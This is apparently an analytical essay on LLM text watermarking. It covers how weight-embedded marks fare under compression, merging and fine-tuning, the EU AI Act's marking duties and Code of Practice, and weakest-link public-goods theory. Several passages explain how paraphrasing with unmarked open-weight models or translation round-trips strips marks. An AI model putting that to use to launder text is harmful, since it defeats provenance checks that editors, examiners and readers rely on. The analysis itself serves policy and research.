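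| Change to the model | Green list learned by training | GaussMark | Christ and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% | 24% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% | 23% |

Compression does little damage to the mark because it is designed to preserve the model's behaviour, which includes the mark. Someone who launders text with a model on a laptop will usually download a compressed version and change nothing else, so the laundered text would still carry a mark built into the weights. But fine-tuning on general web text removes most of every mark in the table.

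Later methods do better, though their tests used different models and thresholds, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Te Lintelo and colleagues still detected 60% to 66% of texts after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 37% to 39% for GaussMark and 17% to 19% for the learned green list. Xue and colleagues train the model and the watermark together, exposing the mark to the kinds of change most likely to erase it. After 1,500 steps, they detected 37% of texts at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 23% for the best earlier method they tried.

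Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, focus on merging because users have shared more than 40,000 merged models on the hosting site Hugging Face. At each training step, they mix the model with its unmarked original in random proportions and train the mixture to produce the mark. For models merged with one common technique, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points. But fine-tuning marked models on mathematics or German still reduced detection from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on the subject of the new training, and to between 28% and 40% elsewhere.

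The mark therefore fades fastest in the kind of text that the new training covers. A model fine-tuned to rewrite articles would probably lose its mark first in rewritten articles, the text that someone using it to launder marked articles needs to be unmarked. Bakshi and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect. After they fine-tuned their marked Llama model to follow instructions, the detector still found the mark in all its continuations of news text but in only 70% of its answers to instructions, a category that includes rewriting an article.

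More watermark training helps the mark survive fine-tuning to some extent. Gloaguen and colleagues gave a small model, GPT-2, about 9 billion tokens of watermark training instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detection rate was 81% to 91% at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 48% for the usual amount of watermark training. After the same number of steps on web text, it was only 57% to 63%, compared with 47%. The researchers warn that this much training would be expensive for large models.

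Fine-tuning takes more skill than running a downloaded model, but only one person has to do it and upload the result. Everyone else can then download that version as easily as the marked one. Many would download it because they want a model that is better at German or mathematics, without any interest in watermarks.

Most of these tests also had the marked model continue a passage or answer a question. A model that restates someone else's article has less freedom to choose its words, so its own mark would probably be weaker than in these tests.

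### What the proofs guarantee

Christ and colleagues prove, under specific assumptions, that their mark is "unremovable". The scores they alter can be treated as a list of n numbers, where n is the size of the vocabulary. Adding the mark moves the list a short distance in a secret direction, and removing it requires moving the list back. An attacker who does not know the direction has to make a change nearly √n times as large, which ruins the model.

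The proof by Christ and colleagues assumes that the marked model is the attacker's best guess at the original, with every direction of error equally likely. Anyone who has the original weights can find the direction by subtracting them from the marked weights. Christ and colleagues also accept that no mark can hold against an attacker who knows enough about good text to train an unmarked model. Someone who wants unmarked text and already has another good unmarked model is in much the same position, because they don't need to attack the marked one.

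For marks detected from text, the proof covers only attackers who change the added numbers and leave the rest of the model unchanged, so it doesn't conflict with the 24% in the table, which came from fine-tuning. At one of the weaker settings, the proof also gives no useful guarantee for texts with fewer than about 125 different tokens, and most responses in the experiments had fewer than 100.

GaussMark instead guarantees its false-positive rate. If a text was written independently of the key, its score follows the standard normal distribution, whoever wrote it. A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate therefore gives exactly that rate, with almost no further assumptions. Block and colleagues' proof of how often the detector finds the mark covers only a simplified model, and they do not prove that the mark survives fine-tuning or merging.

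The newer methods don't even guarantee a false positive rate, so their developers have to set thresholds by testing unmarked text, and those thresholds can be wrong. When te Lintelo and colleagues set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate using only the unmarked model's own output, it flagged 4.7% of human-written texts for one model. They corrected this by also testing human writing and the output of other models.

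False positives would also add up across developers. An editor who does not know which model rewrote an article would have to try every developer's detector. With 20 detectors, each with an independent false-positive rate of 1%, there would be an 18% chance that at least one flags an article written by a person.

### The models already downloaded

All these methods apply to models that nobody has published yet. The developer can delete the public copy of a released model, change the licence or release a marked successor, but a downloaded copy is a file on someone's own disk that keeps working without an internet connection or anyone's permission. When Gloaguen and colleagues wrote in early 2025, Hugging Face hosted almost 200,000 language models with more than 200 million downloads.

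Replacing the public copy of a model with a marked one would achieve little. Bakshi and colleagues say their method does not work for models whose original weights are already public, because subtracting the original weights from the marked ones reveals the mark. Te Lintelo and colleagues' method has the same limit, since comparing the two versions would show which experts had changed. The eight models they marked are all publicly available without the mark, so those experiments show how a developer could mark its next model.

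Bakshi and colleagues published their code to encourage developers to mark models before release, which suggests that few did so in August 2026. Marking need not take much computing power. Scharff and colleagues trained their merge-resistant mark into a model with 8 billion parameters in about six hours on eight graphics processors. But nobody can recall the capable models already released without a mark, and each new unmarked release adds to their number.

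### How good a rewriter has to be

Whether open-weight models already in circulation matter depends on how capable a model must be to rewrite text. Rewording takes less ability than composing, as Goedecke argues, and it does not require up-to-date knowledge, because the facts are already in the text the model is given.

Te Lintelo and colleagues tested paraphrasing of their marked text with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from September 2024 with about 7 billion parameters. The model removed much of the mark, and by an automated measure its paraphrases stayed close to the originals in meaning. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, a model of that size takes up roughly 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop.

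However, this is only one test of one rewriter, and it does not show how quality changes with model size or whether readers would find the paraphrases as good as the originals. An automated similarity score can also miss a small but serious error, such as a dropped "not" or a changed number. Anyone removing the mark who cares about accuracy would have to compare the two versions, which takes time but no special skill.

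The gap between open and closed models matters more when a model writes text from scratch. Gloaguen and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that the latest Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models had nearly caught up with the best closed ones, and Scharff and colleagues described open models in July 2026 as close to the state of the art. The best open-weight models are still some months behind. Someone who wants the strongest available analysis therefore has a reason to generate it with a closed model and then remove the mark, but an open model is good enough to write a competent article on heat pumps.

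Older unmarked models could plausibly become less useful for removing marks from advertising or journalism, where texts compete on quality. If readers get used to better prose, text rewritten by a model from 2024 may begin to look clumsy, and people who want to hide a mark will need newer models, which developers could by then have marked. This is less plausible for a student essay or a product review, which only has to look like the work of an ordinary person. The older model also does not have to replace all of the stronger model's prose, since changing a quarter of the words is often enough to hide the mark.

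Owners can also improve old models by fine-tuning them on newer writing. If that writing comes from a marked model, the old model may pick up the mark. Te Lintelo and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is not a mixture-of-experts model, on 40,000 passages from each of two marked models, and their detector then flagged about 80% of its texts. *TextSeal* (2026) likewise reports that three watermarks passed to models trained on marked output, but its test examines the trained model's predictions and cannot by itself identify a single article. Providers prefer watermarks that hardly affect the text, and these may leave a much fainter trace, since Gu and colleagues found that models learn them slowly. Owners can avoid passing a mark to their model by training it on human writing instead.

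Old models will become obsolete for removing marks only if developers stop releasing new unmarked ones. If a single developer publishes a good unmarked model, anyone who wants to remove marks has an up-to-date replacement, even if all its competitors mark theirs.

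## What the European mandate covers and where it stops

Whether developers keep releasing unmarked models depends partly on whether the law can require them to add a mark. Premise 3 is that the law covers neither open-weight models nor the private individuals who run them. In the European Union, this is true of the published weights and of a person who uses them at home, but not of most businesses that turn the same weights into a rewriting tool.

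### Who has to mark text, and how well

Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, providers of AI systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. A provider is any person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name, whether or not users pay.

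Deployers, who use a system professionally, have a separate duty to label some content visibly. For text, the duty covers only what they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out the odd result that a publisher can run a fully AI-written article without a label, while Claude's watermark marks text that the model only proofread, which the Act exempts. An editor who reviews and publishes the heat-pump article therefore does not have to label it. The watermark is then the only trace of machine authorship that the law requires, and a launderer removes it before the editor sees the text.

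The European Commission has explained its reading of Article 50 in a set of Guidelines. The July 2026 text, *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), is not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission's covering note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready. The Commission's web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), was last updated on 5 November. It offers the Guidelines in 23 languages and describes them as adopted.

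Under Article 50(2), the marking and detection method must meet four requirements, which the July text defines roughly as follows:

- **Effective:** people can use it to tell the system's output from other content.
- **Reliable:** it is accurate on unaltered content of all the kinds the system produces.
- **Robust:** it stays accurate after common alterations and adversarial attacks.
- **Interoperable:** detection works across different providers' systems, whatever technique each of them uses.

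*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) had already proposed a similar line between reliability, which it equates with detectability, and robustness. Under robustness, it counts both erasing the mark to pass off synthetic text as one's own and copying the mark to attribute shameful text to an institution's chatbot. Its definition of effectiveness also includes the quality of the model's writing, which the Commission's definition does not mention. A provider that chooses a weaker mark to protect its model's prose would probably have to defend that choice on grounds of feasibility or cost.

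The European Commission's definition of robustness is broad enough to include laundering. But all four requirements apply only as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Commission judges feasibility objectively, so a small company cannot plead that it lacks the skill, but no provider has to use a technique that is still experimental or not yet available. SAMARK, the meaning-level watermark that generates about 47 tokens for each one it keeps, would probably fall outside the duty today because it is new and expensive to run. If such a mark became cheap to run, the duty would become stricter, because providers must keep up as the technology improves.

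Large companies face a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €500,000 therefore risks at most €15,000, and small operators are the most likely to run a laundering page. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives a maximum of €35 million or 7% for the Act's new ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December, the same day the marking grace period for older systems ended. Text generated before 2 August 2026 needs no mark.

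### The gap between a system and a model

The AI Act exempts free and open-source AI systems from many of its rules, but not from Article 50. A developer who publishes a complete chat program under an open licence must mark its output just as OpenAI must. The exemption that matters for laundering covers components. Developers of free and open-source software, data, models and tools have no marking duty if what they publish is meant to be built into an AI system and is not itself a system. A file of weights on Hugging Face fits that description because it does nothing until someone adds software to run it.

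The European Commission encourages developers of such models to build in marking where this is proportionate and feasible. It goes slightly further for general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most powerful models. A paraphraser small enough to run on a laptop would be very unlikely to fall into this category. Developers of models that do are legally required to reduce the risk, and marking built into the model may be one of their measures "where appropriate".

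There is a reasonable case for drawing the line here, because whoever runs the model can add SynthID-Text without retraining it, whereas a developer who publishes only weights would have to rely on less durable marks built into the weights. But this moves the duty from a few well-known developers to a large number of people who download their models, many of whom no authority will ever notice.

The line is also hard to apply to programs for running models at home. A desktop program that downloads a model and opens a chat window looks like a complete system, so its developer would have to mark the text. A bare engine that runs whatever weights the user supplies looks more like a component. Whether an article has to be marked could therefore depend on which program ran the model, even if the weights and the text were the same.

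### Which kinds of rewriting need a mark

Even a provider with a marking duty does not have to mark everything its system produces. The Act exempts standard editing and any processing that does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The Guidelines sort the common uses of a language model like this:

| What the system produces | Must the provider mark it? |
|---|---|
| A new article | Yes |
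| A summary of an existing text | Yes |
| A rewrite that changes style, structure and meaning | Yes |
| Corrected grammar and spelling, minor polishing | No |
| A translation | No |
| Source code, including comments that are part of it | No |
| Single words, captions and interface labels | No |
| Messages between machines that no person sees | No |

The exemption for code does little to weaken the mandate, since detectors can barely find a watermark in code anyway. The exemptions for rewriting and translation matter more.

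Laundering changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning, and a paraphraser that does this probably still has to mark its output. Under the Guidelines' general rule, editing stops being standard once it materially affects the meaning, style or intent, and a thorough rewording nearly always affects style. The Act's own exception also seems to require that the system leave both the input and its meaning substantially unaltered. A company could argue that its paraphraser is exempt because the Guidelines' example of rewriting that needs a mark mentions changes to "style, structure and meaning". That argument is weak, but the European Commission wants a case-by-case assessment, which gives a company that sells "polishing" some room to argue.

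Translation leaves a clearer gap. If an online service translates the heat-pump article into German and back into English, the wording changes throughout and Claude's watermark is unlikely to survive. Because both steps are translations, the service does not seem to have to add its own mark. This route requires no open-weight model or installation. It would remain open even if every developer marked its weights, unless providers chose to mark translations voluntarily, as Anthropic does when Claude translates.

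### Three users of the same rewriting model

Suppose three parties download the same unmarked weights. The first is a company that runs a web page where anyone can paste in a text and have the model reword it. The company offers an AI system under its own name, so it is a provider and must mark the reworded text. It cannot easily claim that marking is infeasible, because a public version of SynthID-Text exists and the company controls the software. If it complies, the reworded article carries the company's mark instead of Anthropic's.

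Providers must supply both a mark and a means of detecting it. A company without a detector is therefore in breach, and an authority would not need to prove that the company leaves its text unmarked. A service that advertises to the public is easy to find, and anyone affected can complain to the authorities.

The duty also applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output. Incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use alone does not trigger it, so a foreign site that blocks European visitors might escape it even if some of them get around the block. It is also hard to collect a fine from an anonymous operator abroad.

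The second party is a marketing agency that runs the model on its own computers to rewrite copy for clients. If the agency builds its own tool around the weights, it is probably a provider. The European Commission gives the example of a company that develops a generative system in-house for its own use, which has the duties of both provider and deployer. If the agency installs a complete program that someone else has published, the publisher is the provider and the agency is only a deployer. It then has no duty to mark text, and must label only public-interest text that has had no editorial review. The agency becomes a provider if it modifies the program, for example by training it on new data, and puts it into service under its own name.

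It therefore matters how much assembly counts as developing a system, and the Guidelines' examples leave unclear whether merely loading a weights file into a ready-made engine is enough. The agency also cannot rely on the exemption for business applications, because marketing copy is for the public. The exemption covers only strictly technical output that stays inside the organisations concerned and reaches a limited group of professionals.

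Even where the duty is clear, it is hard to enforce against the agency. The text never passes through another company's servers, and a client who receives unmarked text has no reason to complain. An authority would most likely learn of the breach from an employee.

The third party is a student who uses the model at home to rewrite an essay. The Act imposes no deployer duties on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and the July text gives students' homework as an example. The student would not have to label the essay in any case, since it does not inform the public about anything, though the university's rules on cheating still apply. The exemption covers only deployers, but it would be a stretch to call the student a provider for assembling a system, because that would mean treating a program run at home as a system put into service under the student's own name.

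The exemption doesn't cover anyone who regularly earns money from an activity, because that counts as professional. A freelance writer who removes the mark from articles to sell them is therefore not exempt. The exemption also doesn't cover the companies whose systems private people use. If the student uses ChatGPT instead of downloaded weights, OpenAI still has to mark the essay.

### What companies promise under the Code of Practice

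The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, is more specific than the Act. It uses "will" for commitments that authorities monitor and "encouraged" for optional ones. Companies that sign it will put an imperceptible watermark in plain text longer than 200 tokens, such as text in a chat window. Text in a Word file or PDF also needs signed metadata. An earlier draft treated records of generated text as part of the solution, but the final version makes these records optional and accepts a watermark alone for plain text.

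Model developers are only "encouraged" to build watermarking into their models. Meta and Mistral can therefore sign the part for providers, mark the output of their own chat services and still publish weights without built-in watermarking.

Signatories also promise not to supply or advertise tools "whose purpose is to circumvent" the marks. This bars them from selling a product as a watermark remover, but not from offering a general chat model that happens to paraphrase well. The promise doesn't bind companies that have not signed. Signatories must also forbid their users to remove marks, but only marks in metadata, which plain text does not have. For models under open licences, the documentation need only recommend that users leave the metadata alone.

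Under the Code's robustness commitments, a mark should withstand typical processing, which includes paraphrasing and translation cycles as well as cropping an image or changing a file format. Providers must also assess deliberate attempts at removal. Both commitments apply only as far as is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art, and the Code sets no minimum detection rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their marks with internal ones and may choose whether to involve outside experts. A provider could therefore test its watermark against paraphrasing, find that it seldom survives, document the result and still argue that it has complied.

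The detector rules also fall short of the Act's aim. The Guidelines require providers to make detection available to the people likely to see the content, but the Code lets providers restrict access to their text detectors, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, because weak results could mislead the public. The restriction is supposed to end when better detectors become standard, but it has no fixed end date. In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, Byrne (2026) reports that Scott Aaronson, who used to work at OpenAI, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still has no effective detection tools.

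By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They can agree on a standard way to send a text to the relevant detectors, run a shared detector, or add a publicly readable signpost that indicates which detector to use. With a signpost, an editor would not have to try 20 detectors, each of which adds to the chance of a false positive. In plain text, however, the signpost would have to be another pattern in the characters or words, and a rewrite would probably remove it along with the watermark. Someone trying to remove the watermark could also check for the signpost to see whether the text needs more rewriting.

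Signing the Code does not prove compliance. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, note that it does not create the legal presumption of compliance that companies get from following the EU's harmonised technical standards. Signing mainly makes supervision easier. Authorities will concentrate on whether signatories have kept their commitments, and may reduce a fine because of those commitments. A company that has not signed should explain how its own measures compare with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. This puts some pressure on xAI or DeepSeek where they offer a chatbot in Europe, but none on a developer that publishes only weights.

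### What compliance can mean when a rewrite removes the mark

No existing watermark survives every rewrite, so complying with the mandate has to mean meeting some standard lower than preventing removal. Neither the Act nor the Code states that standard as a number. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek et al., 2025) argues that nobody can verify compliance without a threshold for acceptable degradation, and that companies can install weak marks while claiming to follow the policy. It adds that Article 50 requires no shared test protocol, independent audit or detector outside the vendor's control. The paper says watermarking could become either trusted infrastructure or a "compliance ritual".

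The reference to the state of the art only partly fills this gap. The Commission defines it as what the field accepts as good practice, and for text watermarks the field is largely the companies that have to comply. If they all choose marks that preserve text quality but disappear when the text is paraphrased, it becomes harder to show that any one of them has fallen short of the standard.

Delbianco and colleagues propose that each provider issue a certificate before release, listing the text types, lengths, languages and edits for which the detector works, with the error rates for each. Providers would then recalibrate the detector as conditions change. An average score across all texts would not be enough, because it would hide the difference between how well the detector works on a long untouched essay and on a short edited one.

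Their mathematics shows how easily a provider could promise too much. As in the earlier table of edits, if an editor changes a share δ of the tokens at random, the share of positions that keep a SynthID-type mark is

ρ = (1 − δ)⁵

If a fraction ρ of the marked positions survives editing, detection needs 1/ρ² times as many tokens as before. The detector has no way to separate the surviving positions from the damaged ones, so it averages over both. This multiplies the average signal by ρ, and the length needed grows with the inverse square of the signal. If the detector could use only the surviving positions, it would need just 1/ρ times as many tokens.

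If a detector needs at least 200 tokens to find a mark in unedited text, it needs about 570 once an editor has changed 10% of the tokens (ρ = 0.59). The simpler rule gives about 340. In a 400-token text, the same mark stays detectable until about 7% of the tokens have been changed, whereas the simpler rule gives 13%. In their simulation, Delbianco and colleagues likewise found that the simpler rule overstated the tolerable amount of editing by a factor of nearly two.

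The same calculation casts doubt on the Code's 200-token cutoff. One detection rule guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 1%, and for 200 tokens it requires an average score above roughly 0.607. In a one-round tournament where the model always chooses between two equally likely words, unedited watermarked text averages 0.625. After an editor changes 5% of the tokens, the average falls to 0.597, so a typical text no longer passes. Detection may be easier in practice because real watermarks use more rounds and this rule is deliberately cautious, but real text also offers fewer choices between equally likely words, which makes detection harder. A 200-token text can therefore carry the required mark even though a detector can seldom reach a firm conclusion at that length.

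Delbianco and colleagues recommend reporting each result as "watermark supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". The provider collects scores from sample texts with and without the mark, then compares each new text's score with both groups. A score that is plausible for only one group gives a definite answer, and a score that fits both or neither is inconclusive. The provider sets separate limits for the two serious errors, wrongly attributing a text to its model and wrongly ruling out a text that has the mark. These limits hold only if the new text resembles the samples.

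This would protect people from overconfident accusations but would not help much with laundering. If the marked samples are all unedited, a laundered article will usually score like an unmarked text and be labelled "not supported". This is correct by the researchers' definition, because the article no longer carries the mark. If the provider adds paraphrased texts to the marked samples, their scores will overlap heavily with those of human writing. The detector would then have to return "inconclusive" for a large share of human writing to maintain the guarantee that it does not rule out marked text.

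A certificate would still give regulators something to check and a way to compare providers. It might state that a detector finds 95% of untouched 400-token answers and 15% of those that a named model has paraphrased, with a 1% false positive rate in both cases. Someone would then have to decide whether 15% is acceptable. No inexpensive scheme has met a high minimum for paraphrased text, but setting a low one would mean officially approving a mark that paraphrasing usually defeats. A workable rule might set minimums for untouched and lightly edited text, where providers can meet them, and require providers only to publish the detection rate for paraphrased text.

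## Which kind of public good reliable provenance is

The European mandate leaves published weights unmarked, along with whatever people produce with them at home. Premise 4 is that one such gap ruins the benefit for everyone. Whether that is true depends on how the separate efforts of many developers combine to give readers reliable provenance. Economists have a theory of how such efforts combine, and have applied it to flood defences, disease control and computer networks.

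### Sums, minimums and maximums

A public good benefits many people at once, and its provider cannot easily exclude anyone. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. The amount can depend only on the smallest contribution, which is the weakest-link rule, or only on the largest, which is the best-shot rule and applies when several laboratories look for a cure and one finds it.

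His main example of a weakest link is Anarchia, a low-lying island that Brooks describes in detail in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along a stretch of the coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so anyone who builds higher than that wastes the extra effort.

A public good can still be worth pursuing when it depends on its weakest link. When contributions add up, each person can leave the work to others and still enjoy the result. Under the weakest-link rule, an islander who skimps on the dyke floods their own land. Hirshleifer therefore concluded that voluntary provision falls less far short under this rule than when contributions add up.

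Many goods lie between the sum and the minimum. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, call a good "weaker-link" if the smallest contribution matters most but larger ones still add something. One of their examples is protection against computer viruses on a network, where each careful user helps a little even if another user is careless. Richard Cornes suggested a general treatment of such cases in 1993, and Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, develop it with a formula that covers the whole range. With equal weights for all n contributors, it is

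Q = ((1/n) Σqᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here qᵢ is what contributor i provides, Q is the resulting level of the good, and ρ is a parameter that gives small contributions more weight as it falls. At ρ = 1, Q is the plain average of the contributions. Q approaches the smallest contribution as ρ falls toward −∞ and the largest as ρ rises toward +∞.

For watermarks, let qᵢ be the share of developer i's texts that carry a detectable mark. Suppose nine of ten developers each reach 0.9. The table shows Q if the tenth reaches 0.1 or marks nothing.

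| Value of ρ | Tenth developer at 0.1 | Tenth developer at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (maximum) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 (average) | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| −5 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Very negative (minimum) | 0.10 | 0 |

If ρ is negative, a single contribution of zero reduces the whole good to zero. An open-weight model without a mark contributes zero, so premise 4 amounts to claiming that ρ is negative for provenance. If ρ is 1, readers lose only about a tenth of the benefit because of the same model.

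### Two goods from one watermark

Watermarks supply two goods: the knowledge that a marked text comes from an AI model, and the assurance that an unmarked text comes from a person. Individual contributions to these two goods combine in different ways.

Suppose an editor receives 1,000 texts. AI models wrote 500 of them, including 450 from companies that mark their output. People launder 10% of the marked texts, which always removes the mark. The detector finds 80% of intact marks and wrongly flags 1% of texts without one.

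That leaves 405 intact marks, of which the detector finds 324 and misses 81. It also passes nearly all of the 45 laundered texts and the 50 that never had a mark, so about 175 AI texts go unflagged, along with 495 of the 500 human texts. The probability that an unflagged text is AI-written is therefore 175 in 670, or about 26%. If people launder 90% of the marked texts instead, the probability is about 48%, close to the 50% the editor would have guessed without the detector.

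| Marked texts that people launder | AI texts flagged | Flagged texts that are AI-written | Unflagged texts that are AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 99% | 22% |
| 10% | 65% | 98% | 26% |
| 50% | 37% | 97% | 39% |
| 90% | 8% | 89% | 48% |
| All | 1% | 50% | 50% |

The more marks stay intact, the more AI texts the editor can recognise. If another company starts marking, its undisguised texts become recognisable whatever its competitors do, so this good is the sum of each company's contribution. It is also fairly robust, because even when people remove the marks from 90% of marked texts, about nine in ten flagged texts are AI-generated. That would still be a poor basis for accusing a particular student. Premise 4 is false for this good.

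The last column is less simple than the argument for defeat suggests, because for a text picked at random, only the total share of AI text with an intact mark matters. It makes no difference whether a mark is missing because the company never added one or because somebody removed it. If marking companies produced only half of the AI texts and people laundered 10% of those, the editor would face the same 39% as in the third row. An unmarked model therefore does harm only to the extent that people use it.

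The detector's own mistakes account for some of the weakness in negative results that critics blame on the laptop model. Even with no laundering, 22% of unflagged texts are AI-written, and in about two-thirds of those cases the mark is intact but the detector has missed it. A detector that found every intact mark would lower the figure to 9%.

But few readers who want assurance of human authorship are dealing with texts picked at random. An examiner worries about students who would hide their use of AI, and an editor about contributors who would pass off generated articles as reporting. Those students and contributors can choose their model, and if they can get one that leaves no mark, the marks on other models won't stop them. The examiner is then in the bottom row of the table, where a negative result carries no information. Against people who want to evade detection, reliable provenance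 does depend on the least-marked model they can get.

The example also shows that further marking loses value as laundering becomes more common. If the remaining companies all begin to mark, coverage rises from 90% to 100% of AI text. With 10% laundering, the share of unflagged texts that are AI-written then falls from 26% to 22%. With 90% laundering, it falls only from 48.1% to 47.9%. In that case the last companies to comply add little protection, like islanders who raise a dyke that is already higher than their neighbour's.

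### When evaders choose where to strike

The formula gives each developer a fixed weight, whereas evaders move to whichever model suits them. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, model this kind of choice for computer security. Each of N players starts with wealth M and faces an attack with probability p that would cost L. A player can spend on protection e, at a unit cost b, or on insurance s, such as backups, at a unit cost c. The expected outcome for player i is

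Uᵢ = M − pL(1 − sᵢ)(1 − H) − beᵢ − csᵢ

where H is the protection that player i actually enjoys. In the weakest-link game, H is the lowest e that anyone has chosen, and it is the same for everybody. This describes an office network in which one weak password lets an intruder reach every machine.

In their "weakest-target" game, the attacker takes over only the least protected machine, so H is 0 for that machine and 1 for all the others. A spammer behaves this way because any machine can send spam, so the spammer picks the easiest to take over. The players then compete to be slightly better protected than the worst of them, and for almost all settings they together spend more than would be best for the group. A planner who cared about all of them would leave one machine unprotected as a decoy.

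Laundering combines features of both games. The launderer looks for the least protected model, as the spammer looks for the least protected machine. The harm then spreads as it does on Anarchia, because the laundered article reaches readers who have never heard of the model that rewrote it. A decoy would therefore not help, because an unmarked model that attracted every evader would be the gap that premise 4 describes. A developer also gains no safety by marking slightly better than its worst competitor, so the pressure that drives up protection in the weakest-target game is missing.

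Supervised writing is a closer counterpart to insurance. A university can protect itself by having students write under supervision, however many unmarked models exist. Brooks makes a similar objection to the dyke example itself, which is that a nervous islander can build a wall around all of their own land. In his example, two people each own half of a square island. A shared dyke around the coast has four sides, two for each owner. An owner who does not trust the neighbour needs three, including one across the middle of the island. If the neighbour still protects the other half of the coast, they build five sides between them.

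The phrase "ruins the benefit for everyone" is therefore too strong, even for the assurance that a human wrote a text. Some readers can get that assurance separately, as a university can by supervising an exam, though they pay more than a shared system would cost them. Many others cannot get it at all, such as people reading product reviews, who have no way to watch the reviewers write.

How hard evaders try also depends on what evasion is worth to them. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian adds an attacker to his analysis of computer reliability. The chance of failure depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's, and each side compares the cost of a unit of effort with what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter attacks. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender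 has to make the maximum effort and the attacker still keeps trying.

The cost comparison seems to favor a determined launderer over the defender. Laundering one more article costs almost nothing, while a watermark that survives most rewriting is still expensive to run. But someone with little to gain from hiding a text's origin may give up even when hiding it costs little. Both groups face the same watermark and the same unmarked models, but only determined launderers turn provenance into a weakest-link good.

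### If every developer wanted the good

Suppose now that all developers want readers to be able to trust unmarked text. Let v be the value of a working system to a developer, c the cost of one unit of effort, and P(x) the chance that the system works at effort x. Varian shows that each developer would raise its effort until one more unit cost as much as the expected value it added. If P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), for instance, a developer would stop when the chance of success reached 1 − c/v.

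A developer who values the good at 20 times the unit cost would therefore aim for 95% reliability, and one who values it at only twice the cost would aim for 50%. When contributions add up, the keener developer makes the whole contribution and everyone gets 95%. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets 50%, because the keener developer has no reason to exceed what the other will match.

They can hope for 50% at most. If all the others contribute little, it makes sense for a player to contribute equally little. Cornes and Hartley prove that every common level of contribution, from zero up to the most that the least willing player would contribute, is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their own contribution alone. All the players prefer the highest of these equilibria, but each has to trust that the others will choose it too.

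The best-known test of whether people manage this is *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990). Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the set-up. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. In each round a student earned, in dollars,

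0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7, the highest effort, and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, the lowest. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Within ten rounds, 72% of the students had dropped to the lowest effort.

Their caution was reasonable. Compared with a safe $0.70, choosing 7 earns 60 cents more if all the others also choose 7, and 60 cents less if even one of them chooses 1. If those are the only possibilities, choosing 7 pays only when the chance that all the others choose 7 is at least 50%. A player with one partner must therefore be at least 50% sure of that partner, while a player with 14 others who choose independently must be about 95% sure of each one.

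When the experimenters removed the cost of effort, the students had no reason to hold back, and 96% chose the highest level by the fifth round. But 84% fell back to the lowest level within five rounds of the cost returning, so their earlier success had not led them to trust each other. In *Conditional cooperation in two public goods games*, Croson, Fatas and Neugebauer likewise found that people in a weakest-link game match the lowest contribution among the others.

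Later research makes this less discouraging. In *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) review many repetitions of the experiment. The collapse recurs in groups of 6 to 14, but pairs who keep the same partner tend to reach the best outcome. Larger rewards for success also help. In a related two-player game, letting both players communicate beforehand eliminated the failures. They conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it.

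AI companies have some of these advantages. They can talk to each other and see who marks their text. Varian shows that when players move in turn and can see earlier moves, the weakest-link game has only one outcome, the best of the possible equilibria. SynthID-Text also adds almost nothing to the operating costs of a company that runs its own model, so such a company is in nearly the same position as the students whose effort was free. The cost is higher for a developer that has to build the mark into published weights.

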